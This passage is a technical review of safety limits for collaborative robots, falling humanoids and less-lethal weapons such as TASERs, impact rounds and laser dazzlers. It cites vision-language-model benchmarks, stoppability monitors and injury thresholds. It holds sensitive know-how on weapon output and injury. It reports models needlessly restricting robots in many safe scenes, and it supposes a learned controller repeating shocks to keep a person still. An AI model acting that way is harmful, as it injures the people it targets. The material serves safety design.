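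A bound that holds on average can also fail in the cases with strict limits. If hands are trapped in only 4% of the validation trials, a system could misjudge every one of them and still meet a 5% error rate. The engineers would need to check the rate separately for trapped hands, faces and any other case with a strict limit. Pagliarani and colleagues propose the method but report no trials of it. They also suggest that a robot with an uncertain estimate gather more information before doing anything irreversible. An arm can pause and use a second camera angle, which slows the work much less than running at the strict limit all day.

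### Risk scores

*Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (Katranis, Plahl and colleagues, 2025) combines distance, speed and attention into a single score. Each has a human-written formula that gives a score from 0 to 1. The distance score rises as the person gets closer, the speed score rises as the arm moves faster or more directly towards the person, and the attention score rises as the person's head turns away from the gripper. The total is a weighted average in which attention counts twice as much as either distance or speed.

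Katranis and colleagues tried the scoring method on two recordings of a robot handing over an object, one of them staged to be dangerous. The speed scores were almost identical, both peaking at about 0.55. The distance scores differed because the person in the dangerous recording stood close to the arm for much longer. The method is useful for finding out why a workplace is hazardous, which is their stated purpose for it.

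The total would make a poor basis for a speed limit, because a good score on one quantity can offset a bad one on another. A person who watches the arm come straight at them at full speed from the minimum distance scores 0.5. A person at the edge of the arm's reach who faces away while the arm approaches at just over 0.25 metres per second scores about 0.56. The formula rates the second case as more dangerous, although the first person is about to be hit. The total is also zero below 0.25 metres per second, even if the arm is slowly crushing a hand. A filter that used the highest of the three scores would fix the first problem but not the second.

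### Unfamiliar people, blocked views and late readings

Learned perception usually gets worse outside its training conditions. *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (2021) reports on networks that detected contact with a robot and classified it as intentional or not. For the person who supplied the training data, accuracy was about 94% for detection and 90% for intention. For new people, it fell to 90% and 82%, so the error rate for intention nearly doubled.

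Changes in the scene affect learned robot policies too. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) describes tests of vision-language-action models in 66 base scenarios with varied layouts, images and instructions. Changes to the layout or images reduced safety far more than ordinary changes in wording. A developer who tests many phrasings of a command in one unchanged room would miss most of this drop in safety.

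Blocked views are common in close work because the arm often hides the hand. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) compared two sets of cameras in simulated rooms. One set was on the robot's arm and the person's head, and the other added two outside views. With the outside views, two of the three models tested were better at recognizing robot–human collisions. GPT-5.5's score rose from 61.5 to 72.6 out of 100, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 50.0 to 68.2. Even a human expert using the arm and head cameras found collisions with furniture and walls hard to detect, because no camera showed the robot's whole body and a light touch left no visible trace. Extra cameras therefore help, but detecting some contacts requires a sensor in the arm.

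Developers can add blocked views to the training data. Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026), in *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety*, propose listing hazards such as a blocked sensor, simulating thousands of variations of each, and training the perception model on them. They report no results. Simulated obstructions can also only prepare a model for the kinds of obstruction someone thought to include.

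Delay matters even when the reading is correct. A hand moving at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm that approaches at 1.39 closes the gap by 30 centimetres in a tenth of a second. SARA shield can allow for this only if engineers know the longest possible delay. They must treat a vision model that usually returns a result in 50 milliseconds but occasionally takes 500 as a 500-millisecond sensor. Otherwise, the filter needs a timer that restores the strict limit whenever a reading is late.

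### Vision-language models as judges of danger

Large vision-language models can recognise hazards that nobody wrote into a rule, such as a knife pointing at the person about to receive it. In late 2025 they were much better at this in text than in video. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) built tests from hospital injury reports. Three leading models identified the likely type of injury in an average of 92.3% of written scenarios. On video, accuracy was 27 points lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at judging the last moment when a robot could still prevent the injury. Its estimate was within half a second in 56% of the videos, and a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second travels 80 centimetres in that time.

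Wang, Xu and Huang tested a narrower skill that is closer to what a filter needs. They gave models three frames from a short clip and asked whether the robot was safe, touching the scene or touching a person. In a second task, the models had to warn of a collision before it happened. The best score on either task was 56%, compared with about 33% for random guessing and 74% for the human expert. The score averages the three categories and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Across camera inputs, the models correctly classified an average of only 39% of collisions with a person.

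The models also raised many false alarms. With ordinary colour images from the arm and head cameras, GPT-5.5 warned of a collision in 77% of near misses. An overhead map of the room and the movements in it cut this to 34%, but made the models worse at recognising contact already under way. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this study, but they still fall short on broader tests of physical danger.

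*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a wider range of hazards in homes, workplaces and public places. A model had to choose the right kind of response, identify the risk and propose a workable action. On single images, Claude Opus 5.5 got all three right in 56.1% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 55.8%. Both models were more likely to restrict the robot needlessly than to let it go ahead when it should not. Claude Opus 5.5 told the robot to go ahead in 4.6% of the scenes that called for caution and restricted it in 49.2% of the safe scenes. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 6.5% and 41.7%.

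Even 4.6% is far too high for a safety function. A robot that met one such hazard an hour would get a wrong go-ahead about once every 22 hours. At performance level d, a safety function may fail dangerously at most once in a million hours on average. The gap is more than ten-thousandfold, though the comparison is rough because performance levels cover faults in the control system rather than misjudged images. The test scenes came from a video generator, so error rates with a real robot's cameras may differ.

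GPT-6 Astra failed to propose adequate handling in 27.1% of the image sequences where it had correctly decided to continue with precautions and had identified the risk. Smaller models, which are easier to run on a robot, did much worse before safety training. Qwen3.5-4B wrongly gave the go-ahead in 64.7% of the single images that called for caution, and training cut this to 7.0%. On image sequences, the trained version never gave a wrong go-ahead, but it held the robot back in 71.9% of the safe cases.

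*HazardArena* (2026) comes closest to using such a model as a filter. A vision-language model receives the image, the instruction and a description of the planned action, and either passes the robot's command or replaces it with a refusal. Two versions caught 87% and 83% of unsafe scenes while refusing 15% and 14% of safe ones. Both relied heavily on the text. With the image alone, the smaller model refused everything and the larger one caught only 24% of unsafe scenes. This suggests the filter would be much weaker against a hazard that is visible but missing from the task description, such as a hand that has just come to rest under the gripper.

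Given these results, a vision-language model can advise on which limit applies but should not decide it. A sensible arrangement is to let the model lower a limit but never raise one. If it misses a danger, the strict default still applies, and if it raises a false alarm, the robot loses some time. Relaxing the default therefore requires zone sensors, measured clearances or other evidence with a known failure rate.

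### What a camera cannot show

Even a perfect vision model can use only what is visible. A camera can usually distinguish a child from an adult, but it rarely shows whether an older person's bones are fragile. It also doesn't show whether someone is in early pregnancy or takes blood thinners, which can turn a minor knock into serious bleeding. Two people who look the same may need different limits for the same contact, and no filter that relies on camera images can tell them apart.

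Apparent age is also a risky input. A healthy 70-year-old could be given a limit that is too low, and a 50-year-old with osteoporosis one that is too high. A system could reasonably use an age estimate to lower a limit but not to raise it, as with other uncertain readings.

Some of this information can come from where the robot works instead. Pagliarani and colleagues say that a safety claim should specify its intended users, so a care home can set its robots' limits for frail people without identifying who is frail. Odinokov and Yavorskiy give the example of a kindergarten where a robot must place objects at least 10 centimetres from the edge of a table. Because a child may run past at any time, the rule applies whether or not the robot has detected one.

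People can also supply the information themselves. Thumm and colleagues assume that someone tells the system when an unusually large person works near the arm, because their body may be thicker than the clamping check allows. A worker could similarly tell the system to use a lower force limit, which would also lower the permitted speed. Many people would not want to tell an employer about a pregnancy or a prescription, so it would be better to let anyone select the slower setting without giving a reason. Choosing the force limit for that setting is harder, because the pain studies excluded many of the people who would need it.

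None of this helps much with an electroshock weapon, because its target is usually a stranger who has had no chance to declare anything, in a place that nobody prepared. A rule for such a device has to treat every target as possibly fragile or pregnant, unless the people who write it accept that it will sometimes permit a shock to someone who is.

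## Robots that fall when they are stopped

When a robot arm's safety controller detects a fault, it can cut power to the motors and let brakes hold the arm in place. A two-legged robot that loses power mid-step falls over, because it stays upright only while a balance controller keeps correcting its posture. In many humanoids that controller is a learned policy, so stopping the robot safely depends on the same kind of software that the stop is meant to guard against.

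### Three ways to stop a machine

EN 60204-1, the European standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. In category 0, the machine cuts power to its motors at once. In category 1, it keeps the power on until it has stopped, then cuts the power. In category 2, the power stays on even after the machine has stopped. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off.

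That rule suits fail-passive machines, which need no energy or computation to stay safe. A humanoid's safe state is a balanced stand, which requires its balance controller to keep working. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this mismatch the "fail-passive gap". No standard yet covers how to certify a stop that depends on balance.

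Ding and colleagues at Siemens tentatively compare a humanoid's controlled halt to category 1. A robot that needs its motors on to stay standing fits category 2 better. A true category 1 stop is possible only if the robot first reaches a posture it can hold without power, such as sitting. Agility Robotics gave an earlier version of its humanoid Digit a stop that it calls category 1. The motors stay powered until the robot can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

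### A humanoid in a certified cell

Ding and colleagues built a small work cell around a Unitree G1 to find out how much of a humanoid's stop existing methods can certify. The robot picks up and drops a one-inch cube in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor closes off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain (a row of beams) guards the open side. If someone crosses the curtain or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller outside the robot sends a stop command by radio. The robot should then come to a balanced stand and hold it until an operator resets the system.

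The cell has three stages: detection, the decision to stop, and the reaction. Ding and colleagues compare it with a Siemens reference design for the emergency stop of an ordinary machine. In that design, detection accounts for about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the decision for 5.0, and the reaction for 1.5. The total of about 7.4 meets performance level e. The reaction stage consists only of two monitored switches that cut the power.

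The G1 cell uses the same kinds of certified parts for detection and decision, although Ding and colleagues have not recalculated the failure rates for it. Its reaction stage consists of the radio link, a program on the robot's ordinary onboard computer, and the manufacturer's balance policy, with nothing like the two switches. That stage has no established failure rate, so the whole chain has none either. Better sensors or a better safety controller would not change this.

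The table shows how long each step takes.

| Step | Time (milliseconds) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects an intrusion | 11 | Data sheet |
| Input module passes the signal on | 4–10 | Settings |
| Safety controller decides | 15–40 | Measurement |
| Radio message reaches the robot | 30–39, with a cut-off at 192 | Measurement; settings |
| Robot's computer processes the message | 5–20 | Measurement |
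| Robot reaches a balanced stand | 300–1,000 | Measurement |

Ding and colleagues add up the slowest values to get a worst case of about 1.1 seconds. They include the 39 milliseconds they measured for the radio message, but the message can be delayed by up to 192 milliseconds before a timer stops the robot, so the worst case should be about 1.27 seconds.

Ding and colleagues also cut the radio connection in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a stable stand every time, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds, though the slowest stop took longer than their stated worst case. Twelve stops without a fall are encouraging but cannot establish a low failure rate. If the robot fell in 22% of such stops, twelve successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. They leave measuring stopping distances at different walking speeds to a later study.

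### How far away the curtain has to be

A person who crosses the light curtain keeps walking while the robot stops. ISO 13855, the standard for placing such sensors, gives the minimum distance between the curtain and the hazard:

S = K × T + C

K is the speed of the approaching person, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres per second for walking. T is the total stopping time. C allows for how far a hand can reach through the beams before the curtain detects it. For a curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres wide, C is 8 × (30 − 14), or 128 millimetres.

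Ding and colleagues give no value for S. With their 1.1 seconds and a 30-millimetre curtain, S is about 1.9 metres, and with 1.27 seconds it is about 2.2 metres. Both distances are longer than the short side of the cell. If the curtain ran along the long edge of the workspace, the robot would be too close to the curtain wherever it stood. A robot walking towards the curtain at half a metre per second could also move another 0.6 metres closer before it stopped.

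Most of that distance comes from the robot's own stopping time, which depends on where it is in its stride. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but with one foot in the air it generally has to put that foot down in the right place first. Engineers therefore have to plan for the slowest case. Braking harder does not always help, because an abrupt halt can topple the robot.

The formula also assumes that the hazard ends when the machine stops. A standing humanoid can still fall if its software crashes, a sensor fails or its battery runs down. People who would normally approach a stopped machine to clear a jam have to keep their distance until the robot is sitting or supported by something else.

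### How much energy a fall releases

An 80 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor would release about 700 joules in a fall (80 × 9.81 × 0.9). In the spring model, the face limit of 65 newtons corresponds to about 0.03 joules (65² / (2 × 75,000)). The fall has roughly 25,000 times as much energy.

Not all of that energy would go into one person's face, because the robot might hit a standing person early in the fall, and the person's head could move with the blow. But if the robot topples like a uniform rod 1.8 metres tall, its blow would exceed the limit at a lean of less than 2 degrees. At 10 degrees, it has released about 11 joules and the robot's head is moving at 0.9 metres per second. By the spring formula, a blow at that speed puts about 480 newtons on a face that is free to move, more than seven times the limit.

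Gravity drives the fall, so capping the speed that the controller may command does not prevent it. The danger also continues after the impact. An 80 kg robot lying on someone presses down with up to 785 newtons, while the specification's limit for a trapped hand is 140. That gap is too wide for a somewhat looser limit to close, even if a rare accident should meet an injury limit rather than a pain limit, as a company could reasonably argue. Contact limits can still govern how a humanoid uses its arms, but protecting people from a fall requires keeping the robot far enough away from them or making it unable to fall on them.

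### Keeping people away

The simplest rule is to keep everyone farther away than the robot can reach when it falls. Agility's newest humanoid, Digit 5, is 1.8 metres tall, weighs 128.8 kg and can reach objects 2.2 metres up, according to InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026). If it toppled with an arm raised, the hand could land about 2.2 metres from its feet. A circle of that radius covers about 15 square metres, without allowing for walking speed or for a person approaching. With the same assumed centre-of-mass height of 0.9 metres, its fall would release about 1,140 joules.

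Agility's robots already work inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory, according to a mid-2026 Wall Street Journal report in Mint. A cage enforces a fixed limit without cameras or predictions, provided it is strong enough to hold a falling robot. But it also removes much of the reason for buying a humanoid, which is to use it in spaces designed for people.

### Sitting down, collapsing or using wheels

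Agility says Digit 5 can work without a cage. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that the robot moves away, stops, or lowers itself to a seated position when its sensors detect a person. If an 80 kg robot sits down and lowers its centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.5 metres, its motors absorb about 310 of its 700 joules of potential energy in a controlled way. A robot seated on a wide base is also much harder to tip over, and it may be able to stay seated with the power off.

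Digit 5 needs power and working knees to sit down, so sitting helps when a person approaches but not when the battery fails in mid-step. The robot also has to detect the person in time, and it does so with vision-based sensors and AI software, so the problems of learned perception apply. In TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Agility's technology chief calls the computer that runs this software part of the safety case the company is building. Early customers should get the robot in the first half of 2027.

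The German company Neura Robotics plans for its 80 kg humanoid to try to recover its balance if a knee joint stops responding. If it can't, the robot is meant to collapse onto itself "like an imploding building", as Mint paraphrases the founder. Falling straight down would keep the robot off anyone standing two metres away, but it would still release most of the energy and do little to protect a person crouching at the robot's feet. The founder's description still needs to be tested, because a robot with one dead knee may not be able to choose the direction in which it collapses.

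Other companies use wheels instead of legs. Dexmate, based in the San Francisco Bay Area, puts its robot's battery and electronics in a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low. Its co-founder told the newspaper, "It will not fall." A heavy load on an outstretched arm or a steep ramp could still tip such a robot, but engineers can calculate those limits in advance and set them as fixed rules. With those rules in place, cutting the power is again a reasonable fallback. The robot can't climb stairs, but for a warehouse with flat floors, wheels are the strongest of these remedies because they remove the hazard instead of managing it.

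### Padding and softer falls

Padding softens a fall. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 42 kg humanoid wearing pads that are soft in ordinary movement and stiffen on impact. The robot withstood more than thirty dynamic falls with the pads, but broke after one or two without them.

The researchers also measured the pressure on what the robot hit. When it fell on its torso, padding reduced the peak pressure on the floor from 12,280 to 7,160 newtons per square centimetre. When its arm hit a punching bag, padding reduced the peak from 1,940 to 800, still far above the specification's limit of 110 for the jaw muscle. However, a punching bag is a poor substitute for a face, and the team tested no dummies or people.

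No practical thickness of padding would make a full fall acceptable by the specification's standard. A pad would have to compress by almost 11 metres to absorb 700 joules while pushing back with a constant 65 newtons. Padding is still useful for accidental knocks during daily work, and it lets engineers test falls without destroying the robot.

A robot can also learn to fall with less damage. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to detect when a G1 can no longer avoid falling. A second policy then controls the fall. This policy's training penalises hard contact on the head and hands 2,000 times as heavily as contact on the torso, thighs or elbows, because the head and hands contain the parts that are expensive to replace.

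In more than 5,000 simulated falls, peak contact force averaged 4,036 newtons when the ordinary walking policy kept running and 1,279 newtons when the falling policy took over, a reduction of 68.3%. Peak joint torque fell by 78.4%, and the rate of contact with protected parts such as the head and hands dropped from 99% to 0.7%. Much of this gain reflects the choice of baseline, a robot that keeps trying to walk. Compared with damping mode, in which the joints only resist movement, the falling policy reduced contact force by 59%. On a physical robot, the peak impulse was 22.1% lower than in damping mode.

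All of these figures measure damage to the robot, and Meng and colleagues did not measure what a fall would do to a bystander. The reward has no term for avoiding people. The policy learned to throw out the robot's elbows and land on its torso, which protects the cameras but could be worse for someone underneath. The reduced force of 1,279 newtons is still about 20 times the limit for the face, even though the G1 is a small humanoid. The policy is also reliable only on flat or nearly flat ground, not on stairs.

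The fall detector gives about 0.41 seconds of warning before impact. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 66 centimetres in that time, which is not enough to get clear of a 1.8-metre robot, even if they start at once and go the right way. The robot might make better use of the warning by turning its fall away from the person, but nobody trained this policy to do that.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

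Some researchers train a monitor to estimate, moment by moment, whether the robot could stop safely from its present state. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, first trained a policy solely to bring a G1 humanoid to a stand. Tested from 179,650 simulated starting positions taken from recordings of human movement, the policy succeeded 96.4% of the time, and the robot fell in the remaining cases. Stopping became much harder at speeds of about 2 to 3 metres per second.

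Two more networks then evaluate each stop. One estimates the probability that the stopping policy will succeed, and the other estimates how close the robot will come to a fall, based on its height, tilt and speed. The robot tries to stand only if both estimates are acceptable for five readings in a row, which span about a tenth of a second. Otherwise it goes into damping mode and falls.

In one set of 16,161 simulated stops, 797 attempts to stand would have failed, and the monitor wrongly approved 31 of them (3.9%). On the unfamiliar human movements, the combined estimate wrongly approved 18.5% of the failing stops. The paper's conclusion reports the 3.9% alongside the 96.4% success rate, which comes from a different test.

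The monitor also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. If the robot always tried to stand, it would fall 797 times. With the monitor, it would fall about 2,290 times, assuming that damping mode always ends on the floor. An owner may accept the extra falls if a planned fall does much less damage than a failed stop. People nearby are worse off with nearly three times as many falls, unless the planned falls are far gentler or happen well away from them.

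Tests of five motions on a physical G1 gave similar results at the extremes. The motion that the monitor rated hardest failed in 28 of 30 attempts, and the one it rated easiest failed in 3 of 30. The team inferred the falls from the monitor's own output and did not record the robot's pose, so this is weak evidence that the monitor was accurate.

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) use a monitor that triggers the stop before the robot enters a state from which it couldn't stop safely. They recorded a G1 carrying objects from a conveyor, replayed the recorded states in a simulator, and ran the stop from each one to see whether the robot fell or hit something. They then trained the monitor on the results, with extra samples from the cases it had got wrong.

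In five new runs on the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of unsafe states and 70.0% of safe ones, so it would interrupt the robot in many safe states. Because most of the unsafe states in this task involved an arm hitting something while the legs stood still, the results are limited evidence about falls. When the researchers raised the floor friction in simulation, the share of unsafe states the monitor recognised fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot tripped in ways that were not in the training data.

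Sun and colleagues claim that their monitor can meet SIL 2, a reliability grade roughly equal to performance level d, because a stricter setting recognised more than 99% of unsafe states in simulation. A 99% success rate can be enough for SIL 2 if a machine needs the function less than once a year. A monitor that runs all the time must instead have at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. If the robot entered one unsafe state an hour and the monitor missed 0.6% of them, it would fail about once every 160 hours. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, write that such a data-driven method does not by itself support a certifiable failure rate.

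Engineers can still use these monitors to find which movements a robot can't safely interrupt, and then set fixed rules based on the results. For example, they could cap the walking speed well below 2 metres per second whenever people are near, or forbid fast turns. Ding and colleagues recommend restricting the robot to speeds from which it can recover. Some stops may still fail under a speed cap, but a simple safety controller can enforce the cap without relying on the monitor's estimate at the moment of the stop.

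### Reported incidents

There are few published reports of humanoids hurting people. Mint mentions two recent mishaps that spread online, but does not describe either as a fall: a humanoid danced out of control at a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. Manufacturers told the newspaper that they knew of nobody seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. They have an interest in saying so, and few of these machines yet work close to people, so the absence of known serious injuries is not strong evidence of safety.

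*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) lists 126 "documented events" and classifies 18 of them, or 14.3%, as a fall onto a human. The events come from 48 research papers, 15 reports of industrial demonstrations and 63 online videos, apparently one per source. Wen chose the sources to study the warning signs that precede accidents and does not report how many people were hurt. The 14.3% is therefore a share of the examples he collected, and does not show how often humanoids fall on people or what proportion of injuries such falls cause. The paper's detailed example of a robot falling onto a worker is a simulation.

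In about 73% of the events, two or more warning signs, such as a slipping foot followed by a sudden twist of the torso, overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. This may be enough time for a robot to start sitting down, but it leaves a person little time to move away.

### The standard due in 2028

A committee of the International Organization for Standardization is writing a safety standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1. The organisation approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, according to ZDNet Korea. The experts struggled to agree on what counts as a humanoid, and decided to cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to keep their balance and may fall when they lose power, whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. This scope is sensible because it is based on the hazard rather than the robot's appearance.

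TecnoAndroid reports that by September 2026 the draft standard was in committee review and 89 member countries still had to vote on it. The committee aims to publish it in about May 2028. Agility expects to deliver its first cage-free robots about a year earlier, so the first customers will have to judge the company's safety case without a finished standard. The standard will cover only industrial robots, but some manufacturers plan to sell humanoids for homes, where a robot may fall on a child or an older person and residents can't fence off 15 square metres of floor.

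## Limits built into electroshock and impact weapons

Less-lethal weapons are meant to stop or deter a person with a low but not zero risk of death. Keeping people at a distance can protect them from a falling humanoid robot, but a less-lethal weapon has to reach its target, so its limits must apply to the shock or impact it delivers. Manufacturers build some of these limits into the weapon itself, so they apply whether an officer, a remote pilot or a learned controller fires it.

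### Charge and current

A TASER usually fires two probes on thin wires and sends short pulses of current through the body between them. The pulses stimulate the nerves that make muscles contract. The charge in each pulse is its current multiplied by its duration, so one ampere for 100 microseconds delivers 100 microcoulombs (µC).

ANSI CPLSO-17, the American standard for electroshock weapons, limits the charge to 125 µC per pulse and the average current to 2.2 milliamperes. *Effects of Current on Human Beings and Livestock* (Maytum, 2018) gives the TASER X2's published specification as 63 ± 9 µC per pulse at about 19 pulses per second. Multiplying the charge per pulse by the pulse rate gives an average current of about 1.2 milliamperes, so the X2 is at roughly half of each limit.

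The standard needs caps on both charge and current because, as Maytum explains, pulses less than 100 milliseconds apart have a cumulative effect. The X2's pulses are about 50 milliseconds apart. A cap on charge alone would let a weapon fire acceptable pulses too quickly. A weapon firing 125 µC pulses, each lasting 100 microseconds, would reach the cap on current at about 17.6 pulses per second.

Pulse length matters too, because a short pulse stimulates a nerve more effectively than a long one with the same charge. Chiles, Nerheim and colleagues, in *Electrical Weapon Charge Delivery with Arcing*, give the standard's correction, which converts each pulse to an equivalent pulse of 100 microseconds:

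normalised charge = measured charge × (100 + 140) / (duration + 140)

The duration is in microseconds, and 140 is a time constant for motor nerves. A pulse of 80 µC that lasts 60 microseconds therefore counts as 96 µC. The standard also sets a minimum of 60 µC for the normalised charge, because a weaker pulse might not take control of the muscles.

Chiles and colleagues measured five weapons from each of three models. In place of a body they used a 600-ohm resistor, which is close to the average of 602 ohms that other researchers had measured between probes in people.

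| TASER model | Charge feedback | Measured charge (µC) | Pulse length (microseconds) | Normalised charge (µC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X26E, introduced 2003 | No | 99.5 ± 6.5 | 131.4 | 86.6 |
| X2, introduced 2011 | Yes | 63.8 ± 1.7 | 69.3 | 74.6 |
| X26P, introduced 2013 | Yes | 65.9 ± 1.8 | 94.8 | 67.4 |

The two newer models use a feedback loop to regulate the charge they deliver, and their output varied only about a quarter as much as the older model's. This is a better design than the speed clamp in ContactRL, which checks the command but not the resulting motion. The charge also stayed fairly steady when the current had to jump a gap, as it does through loose clothing. As the gap at one probe widened, the X26P's normalised charge rose from 67 to 74 µC and then fell to 63.

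The paper's five authors all worked for the manufacturer, Axon, or were its paid consultants, and its sample of fifteen weapons is small. Adler (2013) described an urgent need for systematic testing and applied a proposed protocol to 336 weapons of two older models. IEC's *Measurement method for the output of electroshock weapons* (2026) now gives laboratories an international method for measuring charge, energy, peak current and pulse rate, but it does not set limits for them.

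NIST, the US national measurement institute, calculates how uncertain such charge readings are, which matters when a weapon's charge is close to the limit. If a reading of 120 µC could be wrong by 5%, the true charge could be 126 µC, just over the limit.

NIJ, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, convened a panel of doctors to review deaths that followed shocks from electroshock weapons. The panel found no conclusive medical evidence of a high risk of serious injury or death from the direct effects of the shocks. It also warned that the safety margins may not apply to small children, older people, pregnant women or people with diseased hearts. The weapon cannot identify people in these groups, so its output cap is the same for them as for everyone else.

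### Time limits

These weapons deliver their pulses for a preset time, which was five seconds in the tests by Chiles and colleagues, or about 95 pulses at the X2's rate. An automatic cut-off ends the shock even if the operator is distracted or the software that triggered it has frozen, as long as the timer runs on separate hardware.

A cut-off limits only one discharge, so an operator who can fire again can keep adding to the person's total exposure. The NIJ panel found that many of the deaths it reviewed were associated with continuous or repeated discharges. This doesn't establish that the extra shocks caused the deaths. Officers are more likely to repeat a shock on someone who keeps struggling, and the panel noted that a combative person in an abnormal mental state may already be at risk of sudden death. But the panel described the risks of repeated exposure as unknown and urged caution.

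The problem could be worse with a learned controller. If developers rewarded it for keeping a person still, it might order a new shock every time the person moved, with each shock inside the five-second limit. A fixed rule should also cap each person's total exposure, using a counter that the controller cannot reset. The evidence gives little basis for choosing that cap, so a cautious rule would allow one discharge and let a human decide on any more.

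### Fires, eye wounds and falls

Charge and current caps limit what the electricity does inside the body, but they do not prevent a fire, an eye wound or a fall. In about 3.9 million field uses, eight people are known to have died after a weapon ignited flammable fumes, and 20 lost the sight of one eye to a probe.

Lowering the charge cap would do little to prevent fires or eye injuries. To cross a gap in clothing, the weapon first creates a spark at up to about 50,000 volts, which can ignite petrol fumes whatever the total charge. A probe can injure an eye before any current flows. Preventing these injuries requires rules about where the weapon may fire, such as not firing near fuel and not aiming at the head.

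Falls are even harder to prevent with an output limit because the weapon is meant to cause loss of muscle control, and the standard sets a minimum charge to ensure that it does. A discharge too weak to make anyone fall would be ineffective, so protecting people from falls also requires restricting the weapon's use according to the target's situation.

### How hard a projectile may hit

Police also use sponge-tipped rounds, rubber batons and bean bags, which work by impact. Air slows these projectiles, so they hit hardest at close range, and manufacturers specify a minimum distance. A 30-gram round carries about 122 joules when it leaves the launcher at 90 metres per second, and 54 joules once it has slowed to 60 metres per second.

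Even 54 joules is 180 times the energy cap that Mulkana and colleagues set for their robot arm. A police projectile is expected to hurt, so its limits concern injury rather than discomfort.

Whether a round breaks the skin depends largely on its energy per unit of area. An impact of 54 joules averages about 4.3 joules per square centimetre over a circular face 40 millimetres across, and about 21 over one 18 millimetres across. In tests on human cadavers that Cynthia Bir and colleagues published in 2005, the chance of penetration reached 50% at about 24 joules per square centimetre over the front ribs and about 53 over the back ribs. A 50% chance of penetration is far too high for a less-lethal weapon, so a limit for actual use has to be well below those figures. The eye needs a separate, much lower limit.

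A broad, soft round can leave the skin intact and still break ribs or injure the heart and lungs. The viscous criterion, VC, measures this danger by combining how fast and how far the chest wall moves inward:

VC = V × C

V is the speed of the chest wall and C is the compression, as a fraction of the chest's original depth. Testers calculate the product, VC, throughout the impact and take its highest value. Suppose a blow has pushed a 24-centimetre chest in by 3 centimetres and the wall is still moving at 8 metres per second. C is 0.125, so VC is 1.0 metre per second. If someone leans on the same chest and compresses it by 3 centimetres at 0.1 metres per second, VC is only 0.0125 metres per second. At the deepest point of any impact the wall has stopped and VC is zero, so testers need a record of the whole movement, not just the final depth.

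Ian Lau and David Viano developed the criterion in the 1980s for car crashes, and European crash tests set the limit at 1.0 metre per second. Projectiles are much lighter and faster than a steering wheel or a car door, so Bir and colleagues fired blunt batons at the chests of cadavers, using 140-gram batons at 20 and 40 metres per second and 30-gram batons at 60. From such tests, researchers associate a VC of 0.8 metres per second with a 50% chance of chest injuries such as rib fractures. Bir's team used the chest movements to develop a mechanical chest with three ribs, which lets laboratories test new rounds without cadavers.

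These tests are useful for comparing rounds, but a value with a 50% chance of injury is weak support for calling a round safe. Because cadavers have no heartbeat, the tests also cannot show when a blow to the chest would stop the heart, which can happen without a broken rib if the blow lands at the wrong moment in the heartbeat. The adult results do not cover children, whose chests are smaller and more flexible.

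VC doesn't measure the risk of a fall, either. A 30-gram round at 60 metres per second has a momentum of 1.8 newton-seconds, enough to change a 75 kg person's speed by only 2.4 centimetres per second. If the person falls, pain or a startled step backwards is a more likely cause, and the danger depends on what is behind them.

### A laser that measures the distance

Some laser dazzlers already have a fixed rule that responds to the target's distance. A dazzler overwhelms a person's sight with a bright beam, usually as a warning to stop. The beam could injure an eye closer than a certain range, called the hazard distance. Because the beam spreads out, its intensity falls with the square of the distance. If a 250-milliwatt beam is safe from 40 metres onwards, its power must drop to about 62 milliwatts to be safe at 20 metres and about 16 at 10 metres (ignoring the beam's width as it leaves the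 device).

An earlier American military model, the LA-9, shuts its beam off when its laser radar detects someone within 41 metres, according to Laser Focus World's *Nonlethal lasers deter attacks and warn away noncombatants*. Its successor, the LA-22 or Glare Recoil, can keep working at closer range because it adjusts its power. JIFCO's *Ocular Interrupters* (2025), a fact sheet from the US Defense Department's office for nonlethal weapons, describes a laser that automatically reduces its power when an object is within the hazard distance.

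*Marines to buy 1,653 eye-safe laser dazzlers* (2018) describes the device's three safeguards. An infrared rangefinder measures the distance to the target and lowers the laser's output as that distance shrinks. A second detector shuts the laser off if someone is too close to the opening. A gyroscope detects sudden movement and keeps the laser off until the device is steady enough to measure the distance again.

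The gyroscope addresses late readings, a problem that also affects robots using cameras. The dazzler switches off instead of relying on the old reading. *GLARE RECOIL*, from the manufacturer B.E. Meyers, describes mounting the dazzler on a remote weapons station, and the interlock needs no input from the person or system aiming it. These accounts come from the company and its military customer, and they explain how the safeguards should work but give no failure rate.

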